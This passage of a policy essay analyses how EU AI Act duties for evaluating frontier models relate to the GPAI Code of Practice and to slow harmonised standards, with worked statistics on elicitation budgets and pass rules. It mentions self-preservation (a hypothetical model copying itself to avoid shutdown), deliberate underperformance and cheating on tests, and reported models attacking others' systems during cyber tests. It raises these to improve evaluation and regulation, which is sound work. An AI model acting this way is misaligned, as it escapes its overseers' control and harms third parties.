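The two demands on the protocol conflict. A protocol becomes standardised when many people use it in the same way, which takes time, but the best way to bring out a dangerous capability is often one that a few people worked out recently. The AI Security Institute faced the same choice when it capped the tokens in its cyber tests. The cap kept the results comparable but understated the models' abilities.

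In the notation used earlier for quality tests, let *s*(*e*) be a model's success rate under elicitation method *e*. Let *e*₀ be the method that a standard prescribes, and *e*\* the best method known on the day of the test. A provider that follows the standard reports *s*(*e*₀), and the amount by which it understates the known danger is

*s*(*e*\*) − *s*(*e*₀)

If a model breaks into a practice network in 20 per cent of attempts with the prescribed software and in 60 per cent with newer software, the provider's report would be accurate and repeatable. It would still be badly misleading, because it would understate the model's achievable success rate by 40 percentage points.

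How serious the conflict is depends on what both terms mean, and the Act defines neither. The more plausible reading of "standardised" is that the protocol must be written down and stable enough for somebody else to repeat. A protocol based on NIST AI 800-2 or on the institutes' guidance would then qualify. One that a provider had just written alone might also qualify, unless "standardised" implies that others use it as well. The word could instead mean that a recognised body has approved the protocol, but this reading is hard to defend. No European standard for evaluating GPAI models existed when the duty took effect, so every provider would have been in breach from the first day. The Act also uses the term "harmonised standards" when it refers to formal standards, as in Article 40.

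"State of the art" also has a modest meaning and an ambitious one. In the formal vocabulary of standards, it means a developed stage of technical capability at a given time, based on the consolidated findings of science, technology and experience. This modest meaning creates little conflict, since standards are supposed to contain consolidated findings. The ambitious meaning includes the latest techniques. Attackers can use these before findings about them are consolidated, so a test that omits them may miss what an attacker can do.

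The text gives some support to the ambitious meaning. M/613, the request for high-risk systems, refers to the "generally acknowledged state of the art", which suggests settled practice. Article 55(1)(a) omits "generally acknowledged", though the drafters may just have been inconsistent. Still, the duty is meant to find systemic risks, and a provider that knew of a much stronger method and did not use it would have trouble arguing that it had tried to find them.

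Pouget and Zuhdi wanted AI standards to be detailed but flexible enough to adapt. A future standard could achieve this by specifying how to identify the model version, count attempts, score results and document adversarial testing, while setting a level of performance for elicitation instead of a technique. For example, it could require the evaluator to use an elicitation method at least as effective as the best one published up to three months before the test, and to record the evidence for that judgement.

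Requiring a provider's method to be as good as the best published one removes some of the legal certainty that makes the presumption attractive. An auditor can quickly check whether a provider ran prescribed software, but comparing its method with the best published one takes an expert, and two experts may disagree. Standards bodies could instead name the techniques and keep revising the list, but a citation in the Official Journal refers to a particular edition. A revised edition would need its own assessment and citation before it gave a presumption, and providers could rely on the old one in the meantime.

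### When a conforming model shows a new hazard

No European Standard yet exists for evaluating GPAI models with systemic risk, but suppose the Commission has requested and cited one. It has detailed tests for help with cyberattacks and biological weapons, but none for whether a model copies itself to other servers. A provider follows every clause, passes and releases its model. Two months later, outside researchers show that the model sometimes copies itself in this way to avoid being shut down when it works as an agent on a long task.

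The protection that the presumption gives the provider depends first on the annex. If the annex states that the standard covers evaluation for cyber and biological risks, the presumption covers only those evaluations. The provider has to show by other means that it evaluated the risk of losing control of the model, and if it ran no such test, it is probably in breach.

But the annex might simply state that the standard covers Article 55(1)(a). The provider could then claim a legal presumption that its whole evaluation is adequate. The Commission could answer that a standard can't cover a hazard for which it has no test, whatever is written in its annex. Or it could accept the presumption and try to rebut it by showing that competent evaluators were already testing for self-copying when the provider did its work. That would be feasible if government institutes had published such tests, but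 much harder if nobody had thought of them.

Even if the provider wins that argument, the presumption covers only its duty to evaluate. Article 55 separately requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft. Once the provider knows about the self-copying, it can't meet the duty to mitigate by showing a certificate for its earlier tests. The Commission can also run its own evaluation under Article 92. If that evaluation raises serious concern about a systemic risk, the Commission can ask the provider under Article 93 to mitigate the risk and to restrict or withdraw the model.

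The Act deals with the equivalent problem for high-risk systems more directly. Under Article 82, an authority that finds that a system poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights must require the operator to address that risk, even if the system complies with the Act.

The provider mainly keeps its protection against punishment for past conduct. The Commission can fine a model provider that broke the rules intentionally or negligently, and a company that did everything in a cited standard has a strong argument that it did neither. This seems fair if nobody expected the hazard, but less fair if the provider's own staff had seen the model copy itself before release, in a test outside the standard, and the provider said nothing. In that case, the duty to mitigate applied before release, and following the standard would not excuse the provider's silence.

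Comparing those two versions shows that providers have an incentive to test only for the listed hazards. A provider that does so learns less, so it has less to mitigate and explain afterwards, while one that looks further may find something that delays its release. Both get the same presumption of conformity. A standard could reduce this problem with a clause requiring providers to search for hazards beyond its list, like the one suggested for red teaming. The provider in the example would then have had to show that it had tried to find unlisted behaviour, and the regulator could have examined how serious the effort was.

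Member states and the European Parliament can also formally object to a harmonised standard, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw its citation. That would stop later providers from relying on the gap, but it would not affect the model already on the market.

All of this assumes that an authority can produce the evidence to rebut the presumption of conformity. Against a well-equipped developer, the authority needs its own evaluators or outside researchers to test the model. The Commission is still building that capacity. The Brussels Times' *EU action plan targets AI misuse* reported in July 2026 that the Commission would invite bids to set up an EU capacity for evaluating advanced models in cybersecurity, which it expected to be running in 2027.

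## From the EU Code of Practice to harmonised evaluation standards

Because no harmonised standard covers frontier developers' duties under Article 55, many developers rely on the EU's Code of Practice. Its part on severe hazards is the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), independent experts whom the Commission appointed to lead the drafting. The non-profit Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the text with a statement from the chairs and vice-chairs. They spent nine months on the chapter and assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have the Article 55 duties.

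### What the chapter requires of an evaluation

Providers that sign the Code, known as signatories, must look for systemic risks of many kinds. Four are compulsory:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents that the model makes easier or more harmful;
- loss of control, when people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model;
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks;
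- harmful manipulation of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions.

The description of loss of control mentions self-replication, so a signatory that never considered whether its model might copy itself to other servers would have ignored a listed risk.

Measure 3.2 requires "at least state-of-the-art" evaluations for each risk. Signatories choose the methods, but they must include open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour and the limits of the model's abilities, so a fixed set of questions is not enough. The Code already has the kind of clause on unlisted hazards that a red-teaming standard would need.

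Appendix 3 requires evaluations to have internal validity (the result is accurate for the test), external validity (the result is a fair guide to behaviour outside the test) and reproducibility. The glossary suggests ways of demonstrating each, such as large enough samples, repeated runs under different conditions and close reading of transcripts. These are only examples, so a signatory could omit any one of them.

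Evaluators must use elicitation techniques that minimise the risk of failing to bring out what the model can do and the risk of being deceived by a model that deliberately underperforms. Their elicitation must at least match what relevant misusers could achieve, and it must also at least match the tools and software that ordinary customers will use with the model.

Signatories must also test their safeguards, including against jailbreaks and against further training meant to remove them. The more a signatory relies on a safeguard to call a risk acceptable, the more thoroughly it must test that safeguard. Its report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, then compares the risk with safeguards in place to the risk with the model fully elicited. ISO/IEC Guide 51 calls for a similar comparison.

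The evaluation team needs technical skill and knowledge of the hazard, which a relevant doctorate or three years' work in the field would indicate. The team should also have enough computing power and, where appropriate, access to the model's internal workings and to the version with the fewest safeguards. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations.

Independent outside evaluators must also test the model, with two exceptions. The first is for a model that counts as "similarly safe or safer" compared with an earlier one. To count, it must, among other things, score no higher than the earlier model on lightweight benchmarks. The second is for a signatory that searched early and found no qualified evaluators. It may proceed without them if it allows for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. Independent evaluators cannot depend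 financially on the signatory, so a testing firm that earned most of its income from one developer would have trouble qualifying to test that developer's models.

The report to the AI Office must explain how the signatory elicited the model's capabilities and scored the tests, and include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Five samples can easily miss cheating. If 4.8 per cent of transcripts contained a successful cheat, as on one of CAISI's internal tests, five random samples would include at least one only about 22 per cent of the time (1 − 0.952⁵). The AI Office can ask for more, but it would need some reason to suspect a problem.

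### The Code's definition of state of the art

The Code's glossary defines state of the art as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice". Best practice means what providers of these models accept at a given time as the best way to assess and mitigate systemic risks. The Code's definition of state of the art therefore includes methods that the industry has not yet accepted. This is more demanding than the usual meaning in standards work, where state of the art is based on consolidated findings.

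This complicates turning the Code into a standard. A committee that works by consensus mostly writes down what its members already accept, which would count as best practice under the Code. A standard made up of agreed techniques could therefore require less than the Code from the day it is published.

Under the Code's preamble, signatories may use a less advanced method if it can conclusively rule out the risk. For example, a provider doesn't need the newest attack software to show that a model unable to write working code is no threat to a hospital's network. Signatories must be able to justify their choice of methods if the AI Office asks, so the Office can at least examine why a provider used an older technique.

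### Legal standing under Articles 53, 55 and 56

Articles 53(4) and 55(2) of the AI Act give the Code its legal role by letting providers rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance "until a harmonised standard is published". Article 53(4), reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 53*, covers all general-purpose models, while Article 55(2) covers those with systemic risk and is reproduced in *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*, from the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the Act. Following a harmonised standard gives providers a presumption of conformity for the duties it covers. A provider that follows neither a code nor a standard must show the Commission that it has other adequate means of complying.

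The Code gives no presumption of conformity. Its objectives state that following it is not "conclusive evidence of compliance" (Samwald et al.). The Commission could accept that a signatory had done everything in the chapter and still find that it had broken the Act, without first having to rebut a presumption.

Under *Article 56*, as amended by the Digital Omnibus, the Commission assesses whether a code covers the duties in Articles 53 and 55, and must take "utmost account" of the Board's opinion. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Commission and the Board have confirmed that this Code is adequate. Under Article 56, the AI Office must also encourage revisions of codes "in light of emerging standards", so the legislators evidently expected standards to influence the Code before any of them replaced it.

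It is less clear what would happen to the Code when a standard arrived. If CEN and CENELEC published a harmonised standard that covered only cyber evaluations, Article 55(2), read literally, would stop providers from relying on the Code for anything, including biological weapons. They might even lose the Code before they gained a presumption of conformity, because the Commission can take months to cite a published standard, as it did with EN 18286.

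A more sensible reading is that a standard replaces the Code only where it covers the same duty and already confers the presumption. This has some support in the Act's Recital 117 (in Mishcon de Reya's copy), under which the presumption follows once a standard has been published and the AI Office has found it suitable for the duties concerned. But a recital can't override an article, and providers would want the Commission to settle the point before anyone publishes a partial standard.

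### Signatories and enforcement

The European Commission's list of signatories to the Code of Practice had 21 names in September 2026, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI has signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list. Article 55 still applies to any of their models with systemic risk on the EU market, but these companies have to show compliance in some other way.

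The Commission's enforcement powers over these models began on 2 August 2026. It can now fine a provider up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. It began with formal requests for information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first requests to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August.

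Mondaq describes two sets of requests. One went to developers of some of the most advanced models and concerned safety, security, independent external evaluations and monitoring after release. The other, on copyright and training data, went to more than 30 companies.

The Commission's tone sharpened in September, after OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that their models attacked other organisations' systems during cyber tests. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes a Commission spokesman telling providers to "get their house in order" and saying that the Commission could recall a model in extreme cases. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reported in October that the Commission had found the two companies' voluntary accounts inadequate and demanded more. The Commission had not established a breach or imposed a penalty.

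These incidents raise the question of whether the Act covers evaluations. It generally exempts research and testing before a product reaches the market, and Hardwareluxx reports that specialists doubted whether the Act applied to the incidents. A Commission official thought it could apply if a model broke out of its test environment and affected the EU market. Appendix 3 of the Code calls for signatories to protect the model's security when they give evaluators deeper access, and another appendix calls for sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments) to stop a model from stealing its own weights. Neither has a specific clause on protecting other people's computers from a model under test, so it would be worth adding one to any standard based on Appendix 3.

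### Making the Code more specific

Signatories can get more detail about the Code's general terms without any change to its text. They have set up a Signatory Taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to help them apply the Code consistently. Its March 2026 meeting covered forecasts and manipulation. The Code requires signatories to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest level of risk their models have reached so far, but they may give a range of dates instead of a full probability distribution. Manipulation presents a different difficulty because tests for it have no clear sign of success. Evaluators have to decide whom the model should try to persuade, of what, and how long the effect must last, and the results would not be comparable if each signatory made these choices alone.

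The Commission also publishes studies of individual commitments, such as *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (28 October 2026), which covers Commitment 8, on who within a company is responsible for systemic risk. It interprets the text by its wording, context and purpose, compares it with good practice in other safety-critical industries, and ends with recommendations and a detailed checklist for Measure 8.1.

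Measure 8.1 was already unusually specific. It lists arrangements, such as a board committee to oversee risk, and a signatory that adopts all of them as appropriate fulfils the measure. Appendix 3.2, on elicitation, has no such list, and a study is arguably needed more there. A study could suggest what it means to "match" a misuser's abilities, though it could not give providers a presumption of conformity.

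Some guidance goes to companies directly. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reported in October that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, had spoken of guiding companies on how to evaluate their models and how long to take. Such advice can be quick and specific, but if it stays private, outsiders can't check whether every company was told the same thing.

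### A draft standard for matching a misuser

Appendix 3.2 requires signatories to "match the model elicitation capabilities of misuse actors relevant to the systemic risk scenario". The chapter doesn't specify how capable those actors are. The only attacker it describes in figures is a team of roughly ten experienced professionals who might spend several months and up to €1 million trying to steal the model. That description determines how well a company must protect its model, but doesn't directly affect evaluations.

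A standard would have to define misusers just as precisely. The draft below describes three experienced criminals who want to break into a regional hospital's network. They have three months and €50,000 to spend on using the model. The figures are illustrative.

| Item | What the standard would state | Is there an agreed method today? |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | Evaluators spend at least as much on the model as the criminals could, and report results at several lower budgets too | Partly. AISI publishes results at several token budgets, but no document sets a misuser's budget |
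| Attempts | How many tries the criminals get, and how many runs the evaluator makes | The formulas are standard, but nobody has agreed on the numbers |
| Tools | Software at least as effective as the best published up to three months before the test | No |
| Further training | Evaluators retrain the model if the criminals could | No |
| Evidence | A record of every setting tried and why, with all transcripts | Largely, in the institutes' shared guidance on automated tests |
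| Pass rule | When evaluators may stop searching, and what success rate is too high | Only the statistics |

Companies' existing practices give the drafters some material. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared Appendix 3.2 with the methods that eight developers had reported. These methods included flexible token limits in cyber tests and results over five attempts in tests on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. However, a developer's choice of five attempts does not establish agreement that five is enough.

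The budget should be set in euros rather than tokens. If the price of using a model halves, criminals can use it twice as much for the same money, and a budget in euros accounts for this without the clause being revised. The evaluator should also report results at a fixed number of tokens, so that readers can tell whether a higher score came from a better model or a cheaper one.

Whether the evaluator should retrain the model depends on how the developer releases it. If anyone can download it, the criminals can train it further, so the evaluator must do so too. If the criminals can only send it prompts, the evaluator could test a version that doesn't refuse requests, to represent a successful jailbreak. Theft of the model would require a separate scenario with a better-funded attacker.

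Records show how hard the evaluator tried but don't prove that the effort matched the criminals' abilities. A direct check would be to hire three people with the right background, give them the same money and time, and see whether they get more out of the model than the evaluator did. If they do, the evaluator's effort fell short. Three months is too long to wait before every release, but a laboratory could run the check once a year on its general method.

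The pass rule is the hardest clause to write. Let *k* be the number of attempts the criminals get, and *τ* the highest acceptable chance that at least one of them succeeds. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p*, the model passes when

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ ≤ *τ*

As in the earlier example of 300 failed attempts, *n* failures in a row let the evaluator be 95 per cent confident that *p* is below the value at which (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. Combining the two gives the number of consecutive failures needed for a pass:

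*n* = *k* × ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *τ*)

With *τ* at 10 per cent, *n* is about 28 times *k*. At an assumed price of €5 per million tokens, €50,000 buys 10 billion tokens, or 100 attempts at AISI's limit of 100 million tokens each. The evaluator would need about 2,840 failures in a row, which would cost roughly €1.4 million. A different price would change the number of attempts, but to prove safety this way the evaluator would still have to spend about 28 times as much on the model as the attacker could.

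The developer can reduce the cost by limiting the attacker's attempts. If its monitoring reliably cut the criminals off after three tries, 86 consecutive failures would be enough, for about €43,000. But the developer would then have to prove that the criminals couldn't open new accounts, which tests the safeguard rather than the model. Without such a limit, a standard could hardly require statistical proof that the model can't carry out the attack. It could instead treat the model as capable after the first few genuine successes, or after the model completes most of the steps in an attack, and make its release depend on safeguards.

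Even the full 2,840 failures would apply only to one elicitation method on one practice network. The standard would therefore need a separate rule for when evaluators may stop looking for better methods. It could require them to continue until doubling their effort raised the success rate by less than five percentage points. Detecting so small a change would take far more than ten runs at each level of effort.

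Choosing *τ* is more a judgement about acceptable risk than a technical matter. Most people may consider a 10 per cent chance of a successful attack on a hospital far too high. The Code leaves such decisions to signatories, which must define their own levels of risk, justify them and add a safety margin that allows for incomplete elicitation, among other things. If a committee of evaluation experts set *τ* for everyone, the public might reasonably want to hold somebody to account for that decision.

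### Whether to convert the Code

The European Commission argues in its FAQ that harmonised standards reduce the risk of legal challenges and support innovation, and that the presumption of conformity gives them an advantage over codes of practice. The argument is about high-risk systems, but a frontier developer facing a fine of 3 per cent of its turnover would presumably value the same legal certainty. Pouget and Zuhdi's warning that enforcement would be inconsistent without good standards also applies, since the AI Office now has to decide case by case whether an evaluation was at the forefront.

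NIST's benchmark draft and the ISO/IEC proposal for part 8 both list comparability as an aim. The Code does little to make evaluations comparable, because each signatory writes its own risk scenarios. One company could test a scenario involving a lone beginner with €500, and another a scenario involving ten professionals with €1 million. Both might comply if they justified their choices, but a lower success rate in the first company's report would not show that its model was safer.

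Defenders of the Code can cite its speed. According to Arab 48, Virkkunen defended the Act's ability to keep up with developments and cited the advice of a scientific panel of 60 experts. The chairs and vice-chairs recommended regular reviews of the chapter, for example every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases. The delay in preparing standards for high-risk systems is a discouraging precedent. In the preamble to the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the European Parliament and Council list this delay among the reasons compliance had become more burdensome than expected.

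The Code's text has not changed quickly, and in September 2026 the Commission's page still presented the chapters of July 2025. But the duties can change without new text, because "state of the art" refers to whatever is at the forefront when the signatory does the test. A signatory must also update its report if evaluation methods improve so much that its earlier assessment no longer holds, and, with some exceptions, every six months for its most capable models. A cited standard with a fixed list of techniques would have neither advantage.

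The other argument for keeping the Code is that it gives the Commission more control than a standard would. Bertuzzi reported that the Commission chose to see how the Code works before requesting a standard. The Commission appointed the people who drafted the Code, assesses whether it is adequate, chairs the taskforce and can issue guidance that the Code must be read in line with. With a standard, it could only make the request, comment on the drafts, and accept or reject the result. The Commission's control is better for democratic accountability, but a provider may object that the same body interprets the rules, changes its guidance and imposes the fines. The Commission also needs enough expert staff to use this control well. The Code's chairs wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people, and worried that it was nobody's job to follow developments at the frontier.

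These arguments apply to some clauses of the draft more than others. The clauses on describing the misuser, reporting attempts and recording settings would go out of date slowly, and standardising them would make results much easier to compare. The best tools and training methods change too fast for a fixed list, and someone accountable to the public needs to decide what level of risk is acceptable. It would therefore make sense to standardise the first group and leave the rest to the Code.

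A harmonised standard limited to that group would run into the problem with the word "until" in Article 55(2), but an international standard would not. The Code's preamble recognises that signatories may be able to rely on international standards that cover its provisions, and Article 56 lets the AI Office encourage revising the Code to take account of them. Signatories could then all test against the same threat, three criminals with €50,000, though they would still have no presumption of conformity.

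## Consensus procedure and the speed at which evaluation methods change

If a committee standardised parts of the Code, the text would have to go through several rounds of comments and votes while frontier models and their tests kept changing. Its usefulness on publication would depend on how long the procedure took and which parts of a test went out of date in the meantime.

### From proposal to publication

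A single rulebook for ISO and IEC committees came into force on 5 October 2026, as ISO (2026) had told its committees in May. In it, ISO/IEC set out these stages for a full International Standard:

| Stage | What happens | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Preliminary (optional) | The committee studies a subject that isn't ready for a project | Up to 24 months |
| Proposal | Participating members vote on whether to start | 12 weeks, or 8 if the chair shortens it |
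| Preparatory | A working group writes a draft | No fixed length |
| Committee | National bodies comment, and the group revises the draft until the chair sees consensus | 8 to 16 weeks for each draft |
| Enquiry | All national bodies vote and comment | 12 weeks, then 8 for a revised draft |
| Approval | National bodies vote on a final text | Up to 12 weeks to send it out, 6 to vote |
| Publication | ISO and IEC correct errors and publish | Up to 6 weeks |

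The votes and consultations take only 38 weeks at their default lengths if one draft is enough at each stage. Most of the remaining time goes on writing the text and dealing with comments, since the committee has to respond to every one.

Once a project is in the work programme, it has 36 months to reach the approval stage. ISO and IEC cancel it automatically if it misses that limit, or if it has not reached the enquiry stage six months before the limit. A full standard can get one extension of up to 12 months, but a Technical Specification can't.

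A standard that used all the time available, including the preliminary study and the extension, would take about 80 months, or nearly seven years. Any time that laboratories spend repeating one another's tests would be extra, because it doesn't count towards the limit.

Committees are supposed to aim for the shortest possible development times. They must also cancel or convert a project that is no longer needed, or that would finish so late that companies would already have adopted something else. But three years seems to be a common plan even for settled subjects. In June 2026 ISO (2026) listed proposals with 36-month schedules on the vocabulary of welded railway track and on valves for ammonia fuel. The committee revising a directory of trade data had planned on 24 months, but within four months of the project's registration, its leader said this was not enough. ISO/TC 154's *change of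 development period for ISO 7372(UNTDED)* (2024) records the extension to 36 months.

A strict deadline also creates a new way to stop a standard. ISO27001security's *Updated ISO/IEC Directives*, a personal commentary by a long-standing member of the ISO/IEC subcommittee on information security, warns that a national body could divert a project it dislikes into side issues until time runs out. It also expects some standards to be less polished because their drafters will have had to leave comments unresolved.

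The approval stage matters most for evaluation methods because nobody can make technical changes during it, so the text can be up to 24 weeks old at publication. If a much better way to elicit a model's cyber capabilities appears in those weeks, ISO and IEC will hold comments about it until the next review.

### Review and revision

Every published document has a stability date, until which users can expect it to stay the same. For the first edition of a standard or Technical Specification, the committee can set this date up to five years ahead. It then decides whether to confirm, revise, amend or withdraw the document. If it confirms the document, the next date can be up to 12 years away, and it can confirm the same document any number of times.

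A committee can start a revision before the stability date, even while the first edition is still at the enquiry stage, but a revision is a new project with its own drafts and votes. The quicker procedures don't help much. ISO and IEC issue corrections only for errors and ambiguities that could lead someone to apply a document wrongly or unsafely, and they expressly exclude outdated information. They can publish a clarification within weeks, but it can't change what the document requires.

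### Two documents on testing AI

According to ETRI, ISO/IEC TS 42119-2, the overview of AI testing, took five years, and very little of that time was spent voting. According to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 2* (2025), the national bodies voted from 9 June to 4 August 2025, and the text went into publication the next day. The project would have been cancelled under the 36-month limit unless about two of the five years were preliminary work.

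Part 7, on red teaming, had not reached a ballot more than 16 months after ISO/IEC registered it in April 2025. This isn't late for an ISO standard, because the working group has until April 2028, 36 months after registration, to get part 7 to its final ballot.

### JTC 21 and the missed deadlines

The European committee, JTC 21, had firmer deadlines because a law depended on its work. According to European Parliament Research, the Commission requested standards for high-risk systems in May 2023 and wanted them by April 2025. JTC 21 missed that deadline, then missed the extended deadline of August that the Commission set when it updated the request in June 2025. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC adopted exceptional measures to have the key standards ready by the last quarter of 2026.

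EN 18286, the quality management standard, was the first to complete the process. Its citation took effect in October 2026, about 41 months after the original request and 18 months after the original deadline. The other standards were still in development that month.

CEN and CENELEC have said more about the aims they had to balance than about what went wrong. They describe a duty to weigh timely delivery against "inclusiveness, transparency, and consensus", and say that JTC 21 has had the widest participation ever in European AI standardisation. More participants usually means more comments to resolve, so wide participation is a plausible partial explanation for the delay. Another is that the technology is new, which Pouget and Zuhdi expected to make precise standards hard to write. A third is that the Act was not final until the summer of 2024, so JTC 21 spent its first year drafting standards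 for a text that could still change.

The first standard to be finished was about quality management, perhaps because committees have written standards of that kind for decades and can do so without agreeing on how to measure anything about a model.

### How late standards postponed the law

The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026 for sensitive uses such as recruitment, and a year later for AI in regulated products. By late 2025 it was clear that the standards would not be ready. According to Leaseurope, the European leasing industry's association, the Commission's first idea was to tie the duties for sensitive uses to the availability of standards and common specifications. A transition period would begin once these were in place, and the duties would apply by 2 December 2027 in any case.

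The European Parliament and Council chose fixed dates instead. Through the Digital Omnibus, they postponed the duties by 16 months for sensitive uses, to that same final date, and by 12 months for regulated products. The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of these duties would have applied.

In the preamble, the European Union says that the standards were late, as were the common specifications, the alternative guidance and the national authorities that would enforce the rules. Together, these delays threatened to raise costs so much that keeping the old date was no longer justified.

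Fixed dates give companies less reason to slow the drafting of standards. If the duties had started only when the standards were ready, companies could have gained time by delaying them, at least until the final date. Now the duties will apply whether or not the remaining standards are ready, so providers may have to comply without them, which is the problem the postponement was meant to solve. The Omnibus also calls for further standards on complying with the Act and product laws together, but these are to build on the cited standards, most of which don't exist yet.

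### How long three evaluations lasted

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems from Epoch AI, a research institute. When it launched in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 per cent of its 50 problems. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, by the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (2026), reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a corrected set of 43 in September 2026, and that Epoch declared the tier saturated. The two scores aren't strictly comparable because the problems had changed. Still, within 14 months the test went from very hard to nearly useless for comparing the best models, and part 7 had gone longer than that without a first ballot.

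OpenAI helped create SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks released in August 2024, and abandoned it 18 months later, in February 2026. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* describes the company's audit, which found that some of the problems were in frontier models' training data. OpenAI also examined 138 tasks that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4 per cent had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. Those flawed tasks, about 82 in all, made up 16 per cent of the set, so correct solutions to all 500 tasks might have scored no more than about 84 per cent.

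METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes with a 50% success rate, based on how long a skilled human would take. METR introduced its current task suite in *Time Horizon 1.1* on 29 January 2026. On 8 May it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a horizon of at least 16 hours. METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable with these tasks. The suite therefore reached its limit for the best models in just over three months, though it still works for weaker ones.

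These three cases are well known, and tests that become obsolete quickly attract more attention than tests that stay useful. None of the three directly measures a severe hazard. But AISI's cyber range "The Last Ones" may also become obsolete quickly, since models went from never finishing it to finishing it in six of ten attempts within a couple of months.

The three tests also failed for different reasons, and a slower procedure might have helped with one of these, errors in the tasks. Epoch's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) reports an update that addressed errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems, and OpenAI found its faulty tests long after the field had adopted the benchmark. If several laboratories had checked the tasks before publication, as ISO and IEC allow for, they could have caught many of these errors, though they could not have stopped the models from improving.

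### Thirty-six months of doubling

If a time horizon doubles every *d* months, then over a project of *T* months it grows by a factor of

2^(*T*/*d*)

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) puts the doubling time at roughly four months, and AISI estimates 4.2 months for tasks that models complete 80 per cent of the time. If *d* is four months, a 36-month project covers nine doublings, a factor of 512. With METR's older figure of 207 days, it covers 5.3 doublings, a factor of about 39. METR's January 2026 estimate of 89 days, for the period since 2024, would give a factor of about 5,000.

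These factors are too far apart to use as forecasts, and the growth may slow. But the committee's problem is much the same under all of them. Suppose it starts work when the best models have a horizon of one hour, and writes a test whose longest tasks take 16 hours. The horizon reaches 16 hours after four doublings, which take 16 months at four months each, or about 27 months at 207 days each. In both cases, the test reaches its limit before the project's deadline.

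The test would also have to last until the first review. A 36-month project and a five-year stability period add up to eight years, or about 14 doublings even at the slow rate. To still be hard enough at the end of that period, the test would need tasks that take a person about 17,800 hours, or nine years of full-time work. At the four-month rate, the tasks would have to take more than 8,000 years. A committee therefore cannot write a fixed set of tasks that lasts as long as an ordinary standard.

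### Does a slow standard have to be obsolete?

The case against consensus standards for frontier evaluations is that standards take years to develop, while methods for evaluating frontier models become outdated within months, so a standard will codify obsolete tests.

The first premise is well supported. The rules set a limit of three years, the first citation for the AI Act took 41 months, and even a Technical Specification, which needs fewer votes, took five years. A well-run project on a narrow subject could be much faster, but it would have to be several times faster than part 2 to come out before a test like METR's stopped being useful.

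The second premise conflates a method with the tasks it uses. METR has replaced and added tasks but kept its basic method, which compares a model's success rate with the time people need. Epoch dropped and corrected problems, but it still gives models a problem and checks the answer. In all three cases, the tasks went out of date much sooner than the procedure.

So the conclusion follows only if a standard has to contain the tasks. Defenders of standardisation can reply that a committee could leave the tasks out and standardise statistics, reporting, competence and documentation, which change slowly.

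This reply is largely right, but of the four, the formulas last longest. In 1927 Edwin Wilson published the interval used above for AISI's results. How to apply the formulas to AI is less settled. In March 2026 METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* described a fix that lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 per cent. At a four-month doubling time, though, 20 per cent is only about five or six weeks of progress. A standard that prescribed the old calculation would therefore have been slightly wrong, but it could not have measured the best models at all if it had prescribed the old tasks.

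Reporting rules become outdated when they leave out details that have come to matter. A checklist from 2022 might not have included the number of tokens a model could use on each task, which now greatly affects the result. The rest of the checklist would still be worth following, and evaluators could add the missing item without waiting for a new edition.

Competence is more doubtful. Unlike a biologist's knowledge of pathogens, skill at getting the best performance from a model does not stay current for years. Someone who tested chatbots from 2021 to 2024 would have the three years' experience that the Code suggests as a sign of competence, but might never have run an agent on a day-long task.

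Part 2 is the best evidence that documentation lasts well. Drafting began before ChatGPT existed, but the document was still usable when it came out because it mostly adapts processes and templates from ordinary software.

### Thresholds, task sets and elicitation

Standards can avoid becoming obsolete by leaving out three of the things that most affect the outcome of a hazard evaluation: how much capability is too much, which tasks the model attempts, and how hard the evaluator tries to elicit its capability.

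Some thresholds, such as "the model must not enable three criminals to shut down a hospital", will mean much the same in ten years, but the test score that corresponds to them will change. Completing half of a set of cyber tasks might be the right cutoff today, but not after hospitals have fixed the weaknesses in those tasks or attackers have acquired better tools. A standard could state the harm and require evaluators to justify the score again each year. But this would leave the hardest part of the judgement to evaluators, who could choose very different scores.

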